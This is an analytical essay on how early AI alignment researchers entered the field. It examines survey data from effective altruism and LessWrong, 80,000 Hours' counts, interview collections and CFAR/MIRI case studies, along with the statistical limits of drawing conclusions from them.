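None of these figures is specific to alignment researchers. Rethink Priorities broke its results down by gender, race and how deeply people were involved, but published no breakdown for people working on AI risk. Such a breakdown still wouldn't show how they entered the field, because the survey asked where they had heard of effective altruism. For example, a machine learning researcher who had worried about AI since reading Bostrom, and joined an effective altruism group years later because a colleague did, would have answered "personal contact".

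The closest thing to a breakdown is a careers report by Rethink Charity, which ran the 2019 survey. Rethink Charity asked respondents which fields they had at least three years of work experience or graduate study in. Of the 1,206 who answered, 103 (8.5%) named machine learning and 13 (1%) named technical AI safety.

Thirteen respondents is a small number, but the field was small too. Respondents with three years' experience in the autumn of 2019 had started by about the autumn of 2016, which excludes many early researchers, such as Alex Turner, who began in the summer of 2018. If all thirteen were alignment researchers, this open survey of effective altruists reached a fair share of the people who had been in the field since 2016. Some may not have been, because respondents decided for themselves what counted as technical AI safety, and graduate study was enough to qualify.

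Rethink Charity also reported separate results for LessWrong members, of whom 14% had three years in machine learning and 4% had three years in technical AI safety. They were roughly four times as likely as the average respondent to have worked on AI safety. This is about the only published figure from the period that connects membership of a community with experience in the field. It does not give the share of AI safety researchers who were LessWrong members, for reasons explained below.

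### How readers reached LessWrong

The LessWrong surveys cover an earlier step, how readers had found the forum. Alexander ran the early ones under the name Yvain. His *2012 survey results* had 1,195 respondents, and *2014 Survey Results* had 1,503. Another organiser ran the survey for *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, which also sought out people who had left for other sites. It received 3,083 responses, but only about 2,050 people answered the question on how they had found the forum.

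| How respondents found LessWrong | 2012 | 2014 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPMOR | 22.1% | 25.6% | 26.4% |
| A link from elsewhere | 23.5% | 30.9% | 13.4% |
| There since the Overcoming Bias days | 22.4% | 14.0% | 8.3% |

Yudkowsky published most of the Sequences on Overcoming Bias, the blog he shared with the economist Robin Hanson, before LessWrong opened in 2009. Readers from that period had already arrived when the first chapter of HPMOR came out in 2010, so their share was bound to shrink as newcomers joined. By 2016, three times as many respondents had come through HPMOR as through Overcoming Bias. In both 2012 and 2014, about one respondent in eight said a friend had referred them, slightly below the share of effective altruists who named a personal contact.

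A quarter of a forum's readers is a lot for one piece of fan fiction to bring in, and it supports Oliver Habryka's impression that Turner's route was common, at least as far as the forum. It doesn't show how many of those readers went on to work on alignment. The number who had come through HPMOR was 262 in 2012 and 385 in 2014. Each group was several times larger than the whole field in 2019, so nearly all of them must have gone on to do something else.

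People could read the forum without agreeing with its founder about AI, or even having read him. In 2012 about a quarter of respondents had read nearly all of the Sequences, while 8.4% had not known they existed before taking the survey. Alexander also asked which disaster was most likely to wipe out more than 90% of humanity before 2100. Only 13.5% chose unfriendly AI, fewer than chose an engineered pandemic or environmental collapse. By 2014 unfriendly AI had risen to 16.2% and second place, behind engineered pandemics. In terms of the four stages of entry, LessWrong gave nearly everyone first contact with the idea, but conviction was much rarer, although someone might have thought AI the second most likely catastrophe and still wanted to work on it.

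The LessWrong surveys listed "Computers (AI)" as a profession, and 39 people chose it in 2012 (3.3%) and 42 in 2014 (2.8%). These figures don't measure how many respondents worked on alignment. Hardly anybody did alignment research in those years, so most of the 39 must have been ordinary AI researchers and engineers who liked the forum. The figures don't give an upper limit on alignment researchers either, because somebody who worked for the Singularity Institute could well have chosen mathematics, which had 109 respondents in 2012, or philosophy, which had 36. They do show that LessWrong had a few dozen readers with professional training in AI before deep learning attracted much attention. Any of these readers who later took up alignment could be counted as having entered the field through both LessWrong and professional AI work.

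Alexander was also sceptical of his own numbers because he knew people close to the community who had not heard of the survey until he told them in person, including one who mostly just went to meetups. About half of the respondents were lurkers, who read the site but never wrote on it. An open survey like this reaches many people at the edge of a community and misses some at its centre, where one would look first for people about to join MIRI or one of its training programmes.

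The worst gap in the survey data is from 2017 to 2020. *This LessWrong Survey had the lowest turnout since Scott's original survey in 2009* lists only about 300 responses for 2017. *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) lists none for 2018 or 2019 and just 61 for 2020. OpenAI, DeepMind and CHAI were hiring many of the people who count as early alignment researchers during those years. Someone who read LessWrong as a student in 2014 and joined an alignment team in 2018 might appear in the data only as a student.

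### What 80,000 Hours counted

80,000 Hours, which has tried to move people into AI safety, says it has advised over 100 people on technical AI safety careers. It says "several" of them were already working at places such as DeepMind, OpenAI, CHAI, FHI and Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

That statement covers over a hundred people who had a conversation and several who had a job, which are very different kinds of evidence. In a field of about fifty, even five people would be a tenth of the total, so "several" could be a respectable contribution, though far smaller than a hundred. Neither figure is dated, and some of the hundred may have sought advice after 2019. The claim also doesn't show what effect the advice had. The hundred would include a doctoral student who already meant to work on alignment and asked 80,000 Hours whether to apply to DeepMind or OpenAI, as well as someone who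 had never considered working on alignment.

80,000 Hours kept count of what it called plan changes, cases in which somebody altered their career plans because of its advice or articles, and scored each one. Its summary of its 2022 user survey mentions these scores because it used them to decide whom to email. One mailing list consisted of people whose plan changes were rated from 1 to 10. Another consisted of people rated 0 or 0.1 who were "potential 10s", which presumably means that their plans had changed little so far but might still change a great deal.

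A system like this makes sense for an organisation that wants to know whether its work is worthwhile. It makes the totals nearly useless for counting researchers. One plan change with a score of 10 counts for as much as ten with a score of 1, so a rising total may reflect more people or just a few people with better prospects. And the plan is only a plan. A student who resolves to do a doctorate in machine learning in order to work on alignment has changed plans on the day of the decision, but will reach a first alignment post five or six years later, if ever. (80,000 Hours did keep a separate list of people who had told it that it had helped them to get a particular job, which comes closer to the last stage of entry.)

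The user survey asked people which resources had influenced their careers. Of the resources connected with effective altruism, 61% of respondents said that 80,000 Hours had been the most influential. The next figure given is 7%, for the Centre for Effective Altruism. The 61% figure is much less impressive given who received the survey. 80,000 Hours promoted it in its newsletter and on its podcast, wrote to everybody it had advised, and had its team leaders send personal messages to people their programmes had affected. People who had found the advice useless had little reason to respond.

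When they came across 80,000 Hours, 61% of respondents had already heard of effective altruism, and another 4% said they had learned of it through LessWrong. For most users, then, 80,000 Hours came after a friend, a book or a student group had already interested them. Some of the others appear in the 2019 EA Survey, where 92 people who first heard of effective altruism from 80,000 Hours explained how. Of these, 23% had been searching on their own for something like careers that do the most good. Ethan Perez, who became an alignment researcher, was a searcher of this kind, looking for a useful way to apply computer science.

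The 2022 responses cannot be used to reconstruct the history of the early field. Of the respondents, 59% considered AI safety and AI policy to be among the world's most pressing problems, but the published summary does not include how many had gone to work on either, or when.

### Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler

80,000 Hours has presented two early entrants as examples for others, and both had technical training before they took alignment jobs. One of them, Catherine Olsson, began a doctorate at New York University, where she worked on computational models of human vision. She eventually decided to work on AI safety directly and got a job at OpenAI. She later moved to Google Brain, Google's main deep learning research group at the time, and then to the AI company Anthropic.

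Daniel Ziegler dropped out of a machine learning doctorate at Stanford. He had always enjoyed building things and wanted to help shape the development of AI, so he applied to OpenAI. He spent six weeks preparing for the interview and got the job. 80,000 Hours contrasts those six weeks with the six years the doctorate might have taken, and believes many others could enter the field as quickly.

That may be too hopeful. Six weeks were enough for someone Stanford had already admitted to study machine learning, but they would not do much for a philosopher. Advice could give people like Olsson and Ziegler a reason to use their skills on one problem instead of another, and let them know that someone would pay them to do it. Such advice is easy to give and can be decisive, but only for people who already have the skills or are well on the way to them.

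80,000 Hours' brief accounts of Olsson's and Ziegler's careers cover their training and first posts. They leave out when each person first encountered the idea of alignment and what convinced them, and they do not attribute either move to advice from 80,000 Hours. The accounts are therefore not enough to conclude that career advice brought Olsson and Ziegler into the field, or that their machine learning background was sufficient on its own.

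Career advice also changes what people's records look like afterwards. 80,000 Hours recommended a doctorate in machine learning as the usual first step towards alignment research, and suggested a master's degree or practical experience in industry for those who preferred engineering. People who took this advice acquired the CV of a machine learning researcher. Ten years later, their records look the same as those of people who studied machine learning for its own sake and became worried later, because degrees and job titles don't show whether the worry or the training came first.

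### AE Studio's survey of alignment researchers

In 2024 AE Studio, a company with its own alignment research programme, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and about 250 effective altruists who were not doing technical alignment work. Unlike the surveys above, it set out to survey researchers rather than look for them in a community-wide sample. It recruited nearly all respondents through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum, effective altruism's discussion site, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible respondent.

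Respondents first answered questions about their background and their role in the field, then filled in standard personality tests and a questionnaire on moral values. Next, they said how promising they found different kinds of alignment research and whether they agreed with various claims about the field, and guessed what other researchers would answer. They guessed accurately about the kinds of research but misjudged their colleagues on some of the claims. For instance, they were more hopeful about progress on alignment than they believed their colleagues to be.

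AE Studio does not seem to have asked these people how they entered the field, as the write-up describes no such question. This is a pity, because the questionnaire took only about fifteen minutes, and one more question would have produced answers from more than a hundred researchers, which nobody else had.

Most of the respondents were not early researchers, though. Only about 40% of the sample, or some fifty people, had been in the field for two years or more in 2024, and a respondent would have needed more than four years to qualify as early. The majority were also under thirty, so they were at most twenty-five at the end of 2019.

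How well the sample represented researchers in 2024 is also doubtful. One reader, who had started the survey and given up, expected its respondents to be more junior and less involved than the word "researcher" suggests. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and it listed respondents' employers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and FHI. This only partly answers the objection. An organisation needed only one respondent to be listed, yet the list lacks MIRI, CHAI and DeepMind, which together employed a large part of the early field. Some of their staff may have taken part, since respondents could decline to name their employer. AE Studio's donations also lend some support to the objection. They correspond to 93 respondents, so about a quarter of the sample either didn't meet AE Studio's own definition of an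 active researcher or didn't pick a charity.

If the survey had included a question about how respondents entered the field, recruiting them through LessWrong would have biased the answers. The site's readers would have been overrepresented, so it would have appeared to be an important route even if most researchers had never read it.

### The inversion problem

Rethink Charity reported that 4% of LessWrong members had three years' experience in technical AI safety. This is a share of the community, so it doesn't show what share of AI safety researchers came from LessWrong. A small percentage of LessWrong members could still make up a large percentage of the researchers.

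Statisticians call this mistake confusion of the inverse. To get from one share to the other, one has to know how big the groups are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a community has 5,000 members and that 2% of them become alignment researchers. Suppose also that there are 50,000 machine learning researchers outside the community, of whom 0.1% do. Then

5,000 × 0.02 = 100 entrants from the community

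50,000 × 0.001 = 50 entrants from machine learning

and two-thirds of the 150 researchers came from the community, although 98% of its members never did any alignment research. A member of the community was twenty times as likely to enter as a machine learning researcher. There were only a tenth as many members, however, so they supplied twice as many entrants, and not twenty times as many.

In general, if *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the sizes of two separate groups and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the rates at which their members enter the field, then

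share of entrants from group 1 = *N*₁*r*₁ ÷ (*N*₁*r*₁ + *N*₂*r*₂)

A survey of the community can estimate *r*₁ and nothing else on the right-hand side. If the community stayed the same but 0.4% of machine learning researchers entered instead of 0.1%, there would be 200 of them, and the community's share would fall from two-thirds to one-third. The answers to the community's survey would not change.

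The real numbers are too uncertain to help. The size of LessWrong's membership depends on who counts as a member. In 2012, 1,195 people took the survey, about 600 of whom had ever written anything on the site, and 1,390 accounts had at least ten comments. The available guess for the number of AI researchers in 2018 was 10,000, give or take a factor of ten, and nobody measured the rate at which they took up alignment. A tenfold error in any one of these numbers is enough to turn a large majority into a small minority.

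The EA Survey has the same difficulty on a small scale. Thirteen respondents had three years of experience in technical AI safety, and the rate among LessWrong members was 4%. If 100 respondents were LessWrong members, about four of the thirteen were members. If 300 were, about twelve of the thirteen were. The finding that members were four times as likely to have this experience fits both cases, so LessWrong members could have been a minority of the field or nearly all of it. The thirteen had also all answered a survey for effective altruists, so they would not include a machine learning researcher who worked on alignment but had no interest in the movement.

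The two groups overlapped in reality, as the few dozen AI professionals on LessWrong show, but the invented numbers have so far assumed that they didn't. If 40 of the 50 entrants from machine learning were also among the community's 100, there would be only 110 researchers in total. The community could claim 100 of them, or 91%, and machine learning could claim 50, or 45%. Both claims would be true, and the shares would add up to well over 100% because 40 people are counted in both. Making the shares add up to 100% would require deciding which group gets credit for those 40, which can't be settled by counting.

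Membership also doesn't mean that someone entered the field that way, as Vael Gates's case showed. The 4% include anyone who joined LessWrong after starting to work on AI safety, perhaps because colleagues discussed it there. Asking researchers individually, in enough detail to learn which came first, avoids both the arithmetic and this confusion, if they can be found.

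## Interviews with groups of researchers

In about 2022, an interviewer asked eleven safety researchers how they had got into the field. The interviewer had liked the personal stories in an 80,000 Hours podcast with Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler and wanted more. The resulting post, *How to become an AI safety researcher*, appeared on the EA Forum as part of a project at Nonlinear.

The eleven researchers came from various organisations, jobs and kinds of research. The interviewer pointed out that they were not a random sample. They also included no one who had tried to enter the field and failed. The interviews were meant to help newcomers, so most of the write-up is advice on which mathematics to learn, how many papers to read and how to develop "research taste", a sense of which questions are worth pursuing. The interviewer paraphrases each researcher's account of their own path in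 one paragraph.

All eleven had studied a scientific, mathematical or engineering subject. They all knew effective altruism or the rationalist community, and most were active in at least one of the two. Three had dropped out of a doctorate, and nearly all the others had finished or were working on one. Three people mentioned *Superintelligence* as reading that was especially important to their decision, and three mentioned 80,000 Hours.

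### The eleven paths by stage of entry

The table codes the eleven paragraphs by the four stages of entry. A dash means that the paragraph has nothing on that stage.

| Researcher | First contact | Conviction | Training | First alignment post or project | Began by end of 2019? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justin Shovelain | SL4 mailing list, about 2003 | – | Computer science, mathematics, physics; unfinished doctorate | Singularity Institute fellowship | Yes |
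| Ramana Kumar | The Sequences, from 2008 | – | Doctorate in computer science | Research with Benya Fallenstein, after a MIRI workshop | Yes |
| John Wentworth | At college, source not given | – | Five years as a data scientist | MIRI summer fellowship, 2018 | Yes |
| Alex Turner | HPMOR | *Superintelligence* | Mathematics from MIRI's reading list | CHAI internship, 2018 | Yes |
| William Saunders | Rationalist and EA reading at college | – | Master's degree; Google | MIRI summer fellowship, FHI internship | Probably |
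| Vael Gates | CHAI, in or after 2016 | – | Psychology, neuroscience | One technical project during doctorate | Undated |
| Ondrej Bajgar | Wait But Why article | AI conferences | Self-taught machine learning; IBM | FHI research scholars programme | Undated |
| Dan Hendrycks | Suggestion to go into AI | – | Computer science; doctorate in deep learning | Research on reliability during doctorate | Undated |
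| Ethan Perez | – | Paper on debate | Computer science; doctorate | Safety research during doctorate | Undated |
| Stephen Casper | – | *Superintelligence* | Statistics, machine learning | CHAI internship | Undated |
| Scott Emmons | – | *Superintelligence*, 80,000 Hours | Mathematics, computer science | – | Undated |

None of the eleven clearly started after 2019, but six can't be dated from their paragraphs. Casper, for example, did his CHAI internship before a doctorate that he was still working on in 2022, so he could have started before or after the cutoff. Saunders more likely started before it, because after his first alignment work he began and abandoned a doctorate, worked at the research organisation Ought and moved to OpenAI, all by the time of the interview.

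The missing dates matter most for *Superintelligence*. Of the three people whose paragraphs mention the book, only Turner was certainly an early researcher. Shovelain and Kumar had been reading about the problem for years when the book came out in 2014, so it cannot have introduced them to the problem.

Six of the eleven researchers have no entry under conviction, the stage people are usually most curious about. *Superintelligence* accounts for three of the five entries. That count may overstate the book's influence, because a book is easy to remember and to fit into a paragraph. Someone whose mind changed over several years of conversations would have had much less to tell an interviewer in a hurry.

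### Three accounts of Ethan Perez

Other accounts of Perez's career fill some gaps in his row and change the count for *Superintelligence*. In the podcast interview *Making AI Safe through Debate*, Harris asked him how he had discovered alignment. Perez replied that he had some background in mathematics, wanted to do something impactful with it and got into machine learning. He then read *Superintelligence*, which motivated him to take his first major research internship, at Mila in Montreal. The book therefore influenced at least four of the eleven. Perez may not have mentioned it in the earlier interview, or the interviewer may have left it out.

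Perez was less sure about Bostrom's warnings. He told Harris that he'd had neither the time nor the expertise to judge the specific arguments about existential risk. He did remember an argument that superhuman AI was possible. If a computer could imitate a human brain, even at great expense, people could speed it up or run many copies, and do far more work than any person could. Perez found this exciting, and imagined a thousand copies of himself reading different parts of the internet and reporting back. So a researcher who credits *Superintelligence* may have learned from it that AI would be important, and only later come to worry about alignment.

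80,000 Hours' *Ethan Perez* gives a different order of events. He finds the organisation's website as an undergraduate, starts thinking about the dangers of advanced AI, reads Bostrom and talks to an 80,000 Hours adviser. He then goes to Mila, inspired by proposals for using debate as a safety technique. But Perez told Harris that he came across debate after his first internship, and in the EA Forum interviews he says he read about it in a paper during his doctorate.

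80,000 Hours also says that Perez had a second call with an adviser when he was thinking of leaving Mila to start a robotics company. After the call he decided he should probably get more research experience and a doctorate. He did not mention 80,000 Hours when Harris asked how he had entered the field. The organisation naturally remembers its own part better than other people do, but it may also have kept notes on conversations that Perez had no reason to mention on a podcast about debate.

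### How the paths differed

Shovelain became interested in the field before most of the institutions that people now associate with it existed. He read Yudkowsky and others on SL4, a mailing list about AI safety, threats to humanity's survival and transhumanism, the idea of using technology to overcome human limits. This was two years before FHI was founded and six years before LessWrong. He chose his university courses according to what he thought would help reduce those threats, so his interest in AI came before his scientific education, although his degree subjects alone would suggest the reverse. He started a doctorate, contacted the Singularity Institute, joined its fellows programme and gave up the doctorate.

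Kumar found the same ideas through the Sequences. According to his paragraph, he was reading LessWrong in 2008, but the site opened in 2009, so he was probably reading them on Overcoming Bias. His doctorate was in formal verification and theorem proving, which use mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should, and was only loosely related to AI. He applied to a MIRI workshop while looking for ways to work on alignment, and met several people there. One of his later collaborations, with Benya Fallenstein, won a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. DeepMind, which already knew of him, was setting up its safety team around this time, and he joined in the second round of hiring.

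Kumar's and Bajgar's affiliations are a poor guide to how they entered the field. Kumar worked at an AI company but had not entered from industry, and Bajgar had worked in industry before he joined FHI. As a student, Bajgar read an article on the blog Wait But Why that convinced him AI would be enormously important, and he began teaching himself machine learning, though not safety in particular. He got a job working on text understanding at Watson, IBM's AI division. The job took him to the big AI conferences, where he gradually became worried that the field was moving fast and hardly anyone was thinking about the long-term effects. He then went to FHI, and two years later he began a doctorate in machine learning.

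Hendrycks fits none of the three standard answers. In high school he read *The Limits of Morality*, by the philosopher Shelly Kagan, which motivated him to work exceptionally hard. In Hendrycks's first year at college, Bastian Stern, who later joined Open Philanthropy, suggested that he go into AI, and he chose it over a career in quantitative trading. He picked deep learning for his doctorate when most safety researchers were focusing on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. His paragraph includes a moral reason to do something important, but not when he began to worry about alignment.

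Gates discovered both communities through CHAI, while Kumar had been reading Yudkowsky for years before he met people at MIRI. The general finding that all eleven researchers knew the rationalist community in 2022 doesn't distinguish between these two routes.

None of the eleven clearly followed the simplest version of the machine learning route, in which an established researcher becomes alarmed by the systems they are building. Bajgar came closest, but he went into machine learning because he already thought AI would change the world. *Superintelligence* led Casper to switch from biology to statistics and machine learning, and 80,000 Hours had suggested machine learning research to Perez. Saunders began his doctorate in machine learning after his first alignment work. A machine learning degree therefore doesn't reliably show how these people entered the field, even though most of them needed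 to know the subject.

### How much three out of eleven can show

Suppose, generously, that the interviewer had drawn the eleven at random from all alignment researchers. Three of them credited *Superintelligence*, or 27%, but another random eleven could easily have included one such person or five. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. It comes from a method that, over many random samples, would include the true share about 95% of the time. One standard version, the Wilson interval, is

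[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share in the sample, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96. For *p* = 3/11 and *n* = 11, this gives 33% plus or minus 23 points, or about 10% to 57%. In a field of fifty, that would be anywhere from five people to 28. Adding Perez makes the count four out of eleven and moves the interval to about 15% to 65%.

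(The formula assumes a population much larger than the sample. If all eleven had come from a field of only fifty, the first interval would shrink to about 11% to 54%, which is not much of an improvement.)

The same method is more informative when a finding applied to everybody or nobody. If eleven randomly chosen researchers all knew effective altruism or the rationalist community, the true share would probably be at least 74%. If none of them had become worried only after establishing themselves in machine learning, such people could still make up as much as 26% of the field.

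But the sample was not random, and the formula can't correct for that. An EA Forum writer looking for safety researchers will much more easily find the ones who know effective altruists than the ones who don't.

The comments under *How to become an AI safety researcher* suggest that the eleven were unusual in their education too. At least ten had started a doctorate. One commenter counted 24 technical staff at Anthropic, 12 of whom had doctorates, including nine in physics and none in machine learning, though Anthropic had since hired two people with machine learning doctorates. Another commenter, relying mostly on staff pages and LinkedIn profiles, found that one in eight researchers at Redwood Research had started a doctorate, five in eleven at MIRI and half at the Alignment Research Center. The MIRI figure is the most relevant here because MIRI is the only one of these organisations that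 existed in the early period.

Someone suggested following up the interviews with a quantitative survey. The interviewer liked the idea but had no concrete plans for one, and was slightly wary of tiring safety researchers with questionnaires.

### Three people with machine learning backgrounds

*How I failed to form views on AI safety* describes a much smaller inquiry by a Finnish data scientist who had spent several years trying to understand why other effective altruists worried about AI. She eventually joined AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course run by a Cambridge effective altruism group. In the course's online chat, she looked for people who had worked in machine learning or data science before they became interested in safety, and asked what had convinced them. Three such people answered. They had first heard of AI safety from sources such as 80,000 Hours and LessWrong, but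 all three said *Superintelligence* had influenced them deeply.

One of the people she had approached then commented that he had not mentioned *Superintelligence*, though he had read it several years earlier and generally thought well of it. She explained that she had contacted five people. One never replied, and she had left the commenter out because she understood that he had become interested in safety before he took up machine learning. She had not known that he had done a little academic AI work first. She agreed that including him would make the result three out of four, or four out of four if the book had influenced him.

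The dispute is therefore about who belonged in the sample, and nobody has challenged what the other three said. But with so few people, one decision about eligibility can change the result from 100% to 75%. The three were taking an introductory course in about 2021 or 2022, so they may well have entered the field after the early period.

*Superintelligence* had the opposite effect on the data scientist, who had a machine learning background herself. She gave up on it in 2019, finished it in 2021 and then took AI risk less seriously, partly because of its passages on aliens and simulated universes. She found *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell's 2019 book on the same problem, much more credible. A friend who researched algorithms read both books and had much the same reaction.

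She had also asked friends in her local group what they had read before they were convinced. Most often, they answered that they had always thought the subject was important and had started reading about it for that reason. If many early researchers were like this, those asked which book convinced them would name one they had read when they already thought the subject was important.

### Later entrants' life stories

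Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has published longer accounts from people who mostly entered the field later. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes nine hand-picked life stories from people who had started AI safety work within about the previous five years. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wrote his own list of influences. For the other eight, the AI model Claude summarised the life story, and the person described the most important influences in their own words. Several of the nine are grantmakers or organisers, not researchers, so the stories are useful here mainly for comparison.

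The nine accounts mention many more people than the eleven interviews do. At least six of the nine researchers belonged to a university group for effective altruism or AI safety, while Casper is the only one of the eleven whose paragraph mentions a student group. Some of this difference reflects a real change, since several of the later entrants joined groups and workshops that did not exist before 2020. But the funder's staff member also asked each person what had mattered most and printed the answers at length. Adam Kaufman of Redwood Research credited his job to a conversation in a hot tub at a student retreat, which a one-paragraph career summary would probably have left out.

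Nanda read HPMOR at fourteen and discovered LessWrong and effective altruism through it. At Cambridge he still thought of AI safety as "kind of weird and vague" and expected to go into finance. In a call, 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could explore the field without committing his life to it, and put him in touch with people working in it. After finishing his degree in 2020, he spent a year on internships at FHI, DeepMind and CHAI, then accepted a job at Anthropic. He entered the field a few months after the early period ended, although he had known the rationalists' ideas for most of his teens.

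Ryan Kidd, who directs the research training programme MATS, also read HPMOR and LessWrong at school, but did not expect very advanced AI soon until he came across the idea again through effective altruism in about 2020. He ranked his university group as his biggest influence, Toby Ord's *The Precipice* second and HPMOR fourth, although he had encountered HPMOR first.

Somebody gave Marius Hobbhahn the book *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He studied cognitive science and computer science, then took a master's degree and began a doctorate in machine learning to prepare for work on AI safety. He started safety research alongside the doctorate in 2022, with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on threats to humanity's future. The following year he paused the doctorate, joined MATS and founded Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems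 for deception.

The most important influences Hobbhahn named were people who already took AI safety seriously and encouraged him to work on it, and the personal grants. The grants settled his doubts about money and a stable career and left him with "no excuse anymore". He also named MATS, without which he says Apollo would not exist. He did not name Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he had received about two years before Turner read it. Hobbhahn started alignment research four years after Turner.

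## Researchers who came through the Singularity Institute and LessWrong

Nate Soares, who became MIRI's executive director in 2015, came across Yudkowsky's writing three times before it made him think about AI. In 2008 he read part of a series on quantum physics on Overcoming Bias. In 2010 he read HPMOR, followed its links to LessWrong and browsed the site. Early in 2012 he found the physics series again, this time on LessWrong, and began reading it to test his understanding of the subject. He read the rest of the Sequences around the end of that year, when LessWrong kept turning up in his searches and he heard that HPMOR had new chapters.

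Soares introduced himself on LessWrong in July 2013. He was 23, had studied computer science and economics, and worked as a software engineer at Google. He had taken courses in AI but thought advanced AI was centuries away. He wrote that he had simply never considered the problem of unfriendly AI, and that he needed no convincing when he reached Yudkowsky's arguments about it.

Soares described a slower change of mind in *On saving the world*, a longer post from before he joined MIRI. He distrusted his first reaction because everything he knew about the problem came from Yudkowsky, so he spent many months reasoning through it from the beginning. By July 2013 he agreed with MIRI's conclusions. The two accounts are compatible if the shock came first and the considered agreement later. But in this post he leaves out HPMOR and the 2008 encounter, and says he discovered LessWrong while researching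 a website of his own on clear thinking. Relying on this post alone would therefore give the wrong year and the wrong text for his first contact.

Soares resolved at fourteen to save the world, and he spent most of the next decade trying to design a better system of government. Unlike Turner, he felt that he personally had to act even before he read Yudkowsky's essays, which changed the problem he worked on.

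He still lacked the mathematics, and began learning logic and decision theory from textbooks. MIRI hired him as a researcher in 2014, after he attended one of its research workshops. According to case studies by CFAR (2017), the training organisation that Anna Salamon helped found, Soares credits this to Benya Fallenstein, a MIRI researcher who had asked after him. He thinks it would have taken him at least a couple more years to become involved without her.

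### Meetups and the first workshops

Yudkowsky kept finding that people dismissed the risks of AI or could not think clearly about them. In 2011 Salamon, who had worked at the Singularity Institute since 2008, volunteered to work out what to do about it. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* lists two events that summer, a week-long "minicamp" and a boot camp that ran into August. CFAR grew out of these events and taught general techniques for reasoning and making decisions, usually in workshops of a few days.

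Victoria Krakovna attended one of the 2011 events. She had read rationalist writing online but had not given AI safety much thought. That autumn she moved to Boston for a doctorate and looked up people she had met at the workshop. LessWrong meetups had taken place monthly in Boston since at least 2010, and conversations with people in that circle helped persuade her to take AI risk more seriously. In 2013 several of them, including Krakovna, rented a house together. She met Jaan Tallinn and Max Tegmark there, and the following year the three of them and two others founded the Future of Life Institute.

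In January 2015 the new institute held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought established AI researchers together with people working on safety. Krakovna met the leaders of DeepMind there, which eventually led to a job on its safety team. She told CFAR that she would have been less likely to work on AI safety without the Boston community, and less likely to become so involved in that community without the workshop. CFAR adds that she could not have got the job without her doctorate.

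In her case, about three and a half years passed between the workshop and the conference, and each step depended on someone she had met at the previous one. A survey that asked for the most important influence would record only one part of this chain, perhaps "a friend". The conference also affected people who had no connection with LessWrong. It led Elon Musk to grant $10 million for AI safety research, which the Future of Life Institute distributed. An academic who used that money to start a first safety project would owe something to the Boston meetups, perhaps without ever having heard of them.

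### How MIRI found its researchers

In 2013 MIRI narrowed its work to technical research. It ran workshops where visiting mathematicians and computer scientists worked on its open problems, and it recruited from the attendees. Ramana Kumar made his MIRI contacts at a workshop before going to DeepMind. Justin Shovelain had entered through an older fellows programme. From 2015 MIRI also paid for its Summer Fellows Program, which CFAR ran, originally as a free three-week course for potential alignment researchers.

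The 2016 programme lasted sixteen days. The fellows first spent four days learning CFAR's reasoning techniques, then two in lessons on MIRI's research agenda and three working together on research problems. They spent much of the remaining time practising forecasting and talking individually with MIRI's researchers. The programme was not designed to teach beginners mathematics or programming. Its fourteen participants ranged from undergraduates to assistant professors, and all had some technical background, according to MIRI's *2016 summer program recap* (2016).

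CFAR's case studies and MIRI's staff announcements are detailed enough to place seven people, including Soares and Krakovna:

| Researcher | Training | Text or event | Effect | First known alignment post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares | Computer science, economics; Google engineer | The Sequences, about the end of 2012 | First serious thought about AI risk, then conviction | MIRI, 2014 |
| Benya Fallenstein | Doctoral student, University of Vienna | CFAR workshop, July 2013 | Became willing to take the job | MIRI, March 2014 |
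| Patrick LaVictoire | Doctorate in mathematics, Berkeley | CFAR workshop, 2012 | Helped him leave academia; closer ties to MIRI | MIRI, March 2015 |
| Jessica Taylor | Master's degree in computer science, Stanford | CFAR workshop, January 2015 | Chose MIRI over Google | MIRI, August 2015 |
| Scott Garrabrant | Doctoral student in mathematics, UCLA | Summer Fellows Program, 2015 | Chose MIRI and finished his doctorate early | MIRI, December 2015 |
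| Tsvi Benson-Tilsen | Graduate student in logic, Berkeley | Summer Fellows Program, 2015 | Started research without waiting to qualify | MIRI research associate, by January 2017 |
| Victoria Krakovna | Doctorate, begun in 2011 | Workshop in 2011, then Boston meetups | Took AI risk more seriously | DeepMind, by January 2017 |

CFAR's case studies of Fallenstein, Garrabrant, Taylor, LaVictoire and Benson-Tilsen don't include where any of them first heard of alignment, because CFAR asked them what its workshops had changed. Before the workshops, Fallenstein had already done research with MIRI, which had discussed hiring her, and Garrabrant had made progress on some of MIRI's problems. Taylor belonged to the rationalist community around San Francisco, LaVictoire knew people at MIRI, and Benson-Tilsen was interested in AI safety. The case studies give no evidence that the five had read the Sequences.

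For these five, the workshops mostly affected the decision to take up the work. Fallenstein found the idea of leaving her doctorate unbearable but could not explain why. Shortly after the workshop, a CFAR staff member talked with her and helped her identify the drawbacks, which turned out to be fixable. Garrabrant had a year of his doctorate left and was undecided between MIRI and a postdoctoral position in combinatorics. The people he met at the summer programme made him enthusiastic about MIRI and encouraged him to graduate at an odd time of year, and he finished in five months. Benson-Tilsen had assumed he would need several more years of study before he could contribute.

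Taylor is the hardest of the seven to assign to one route. She had studied machine learning at Stanford, and before the workshop she expected to do machine learning research at Google, hoping it would have some effect on AI safety. Instead she went to MIRI and led its research on machine learning systems. Soares doubts MIRI would have pursued that research without her. If she had gone to Google, she would seem to have entered the field through an industrial laboratory, even though her training and friends would have been the same.

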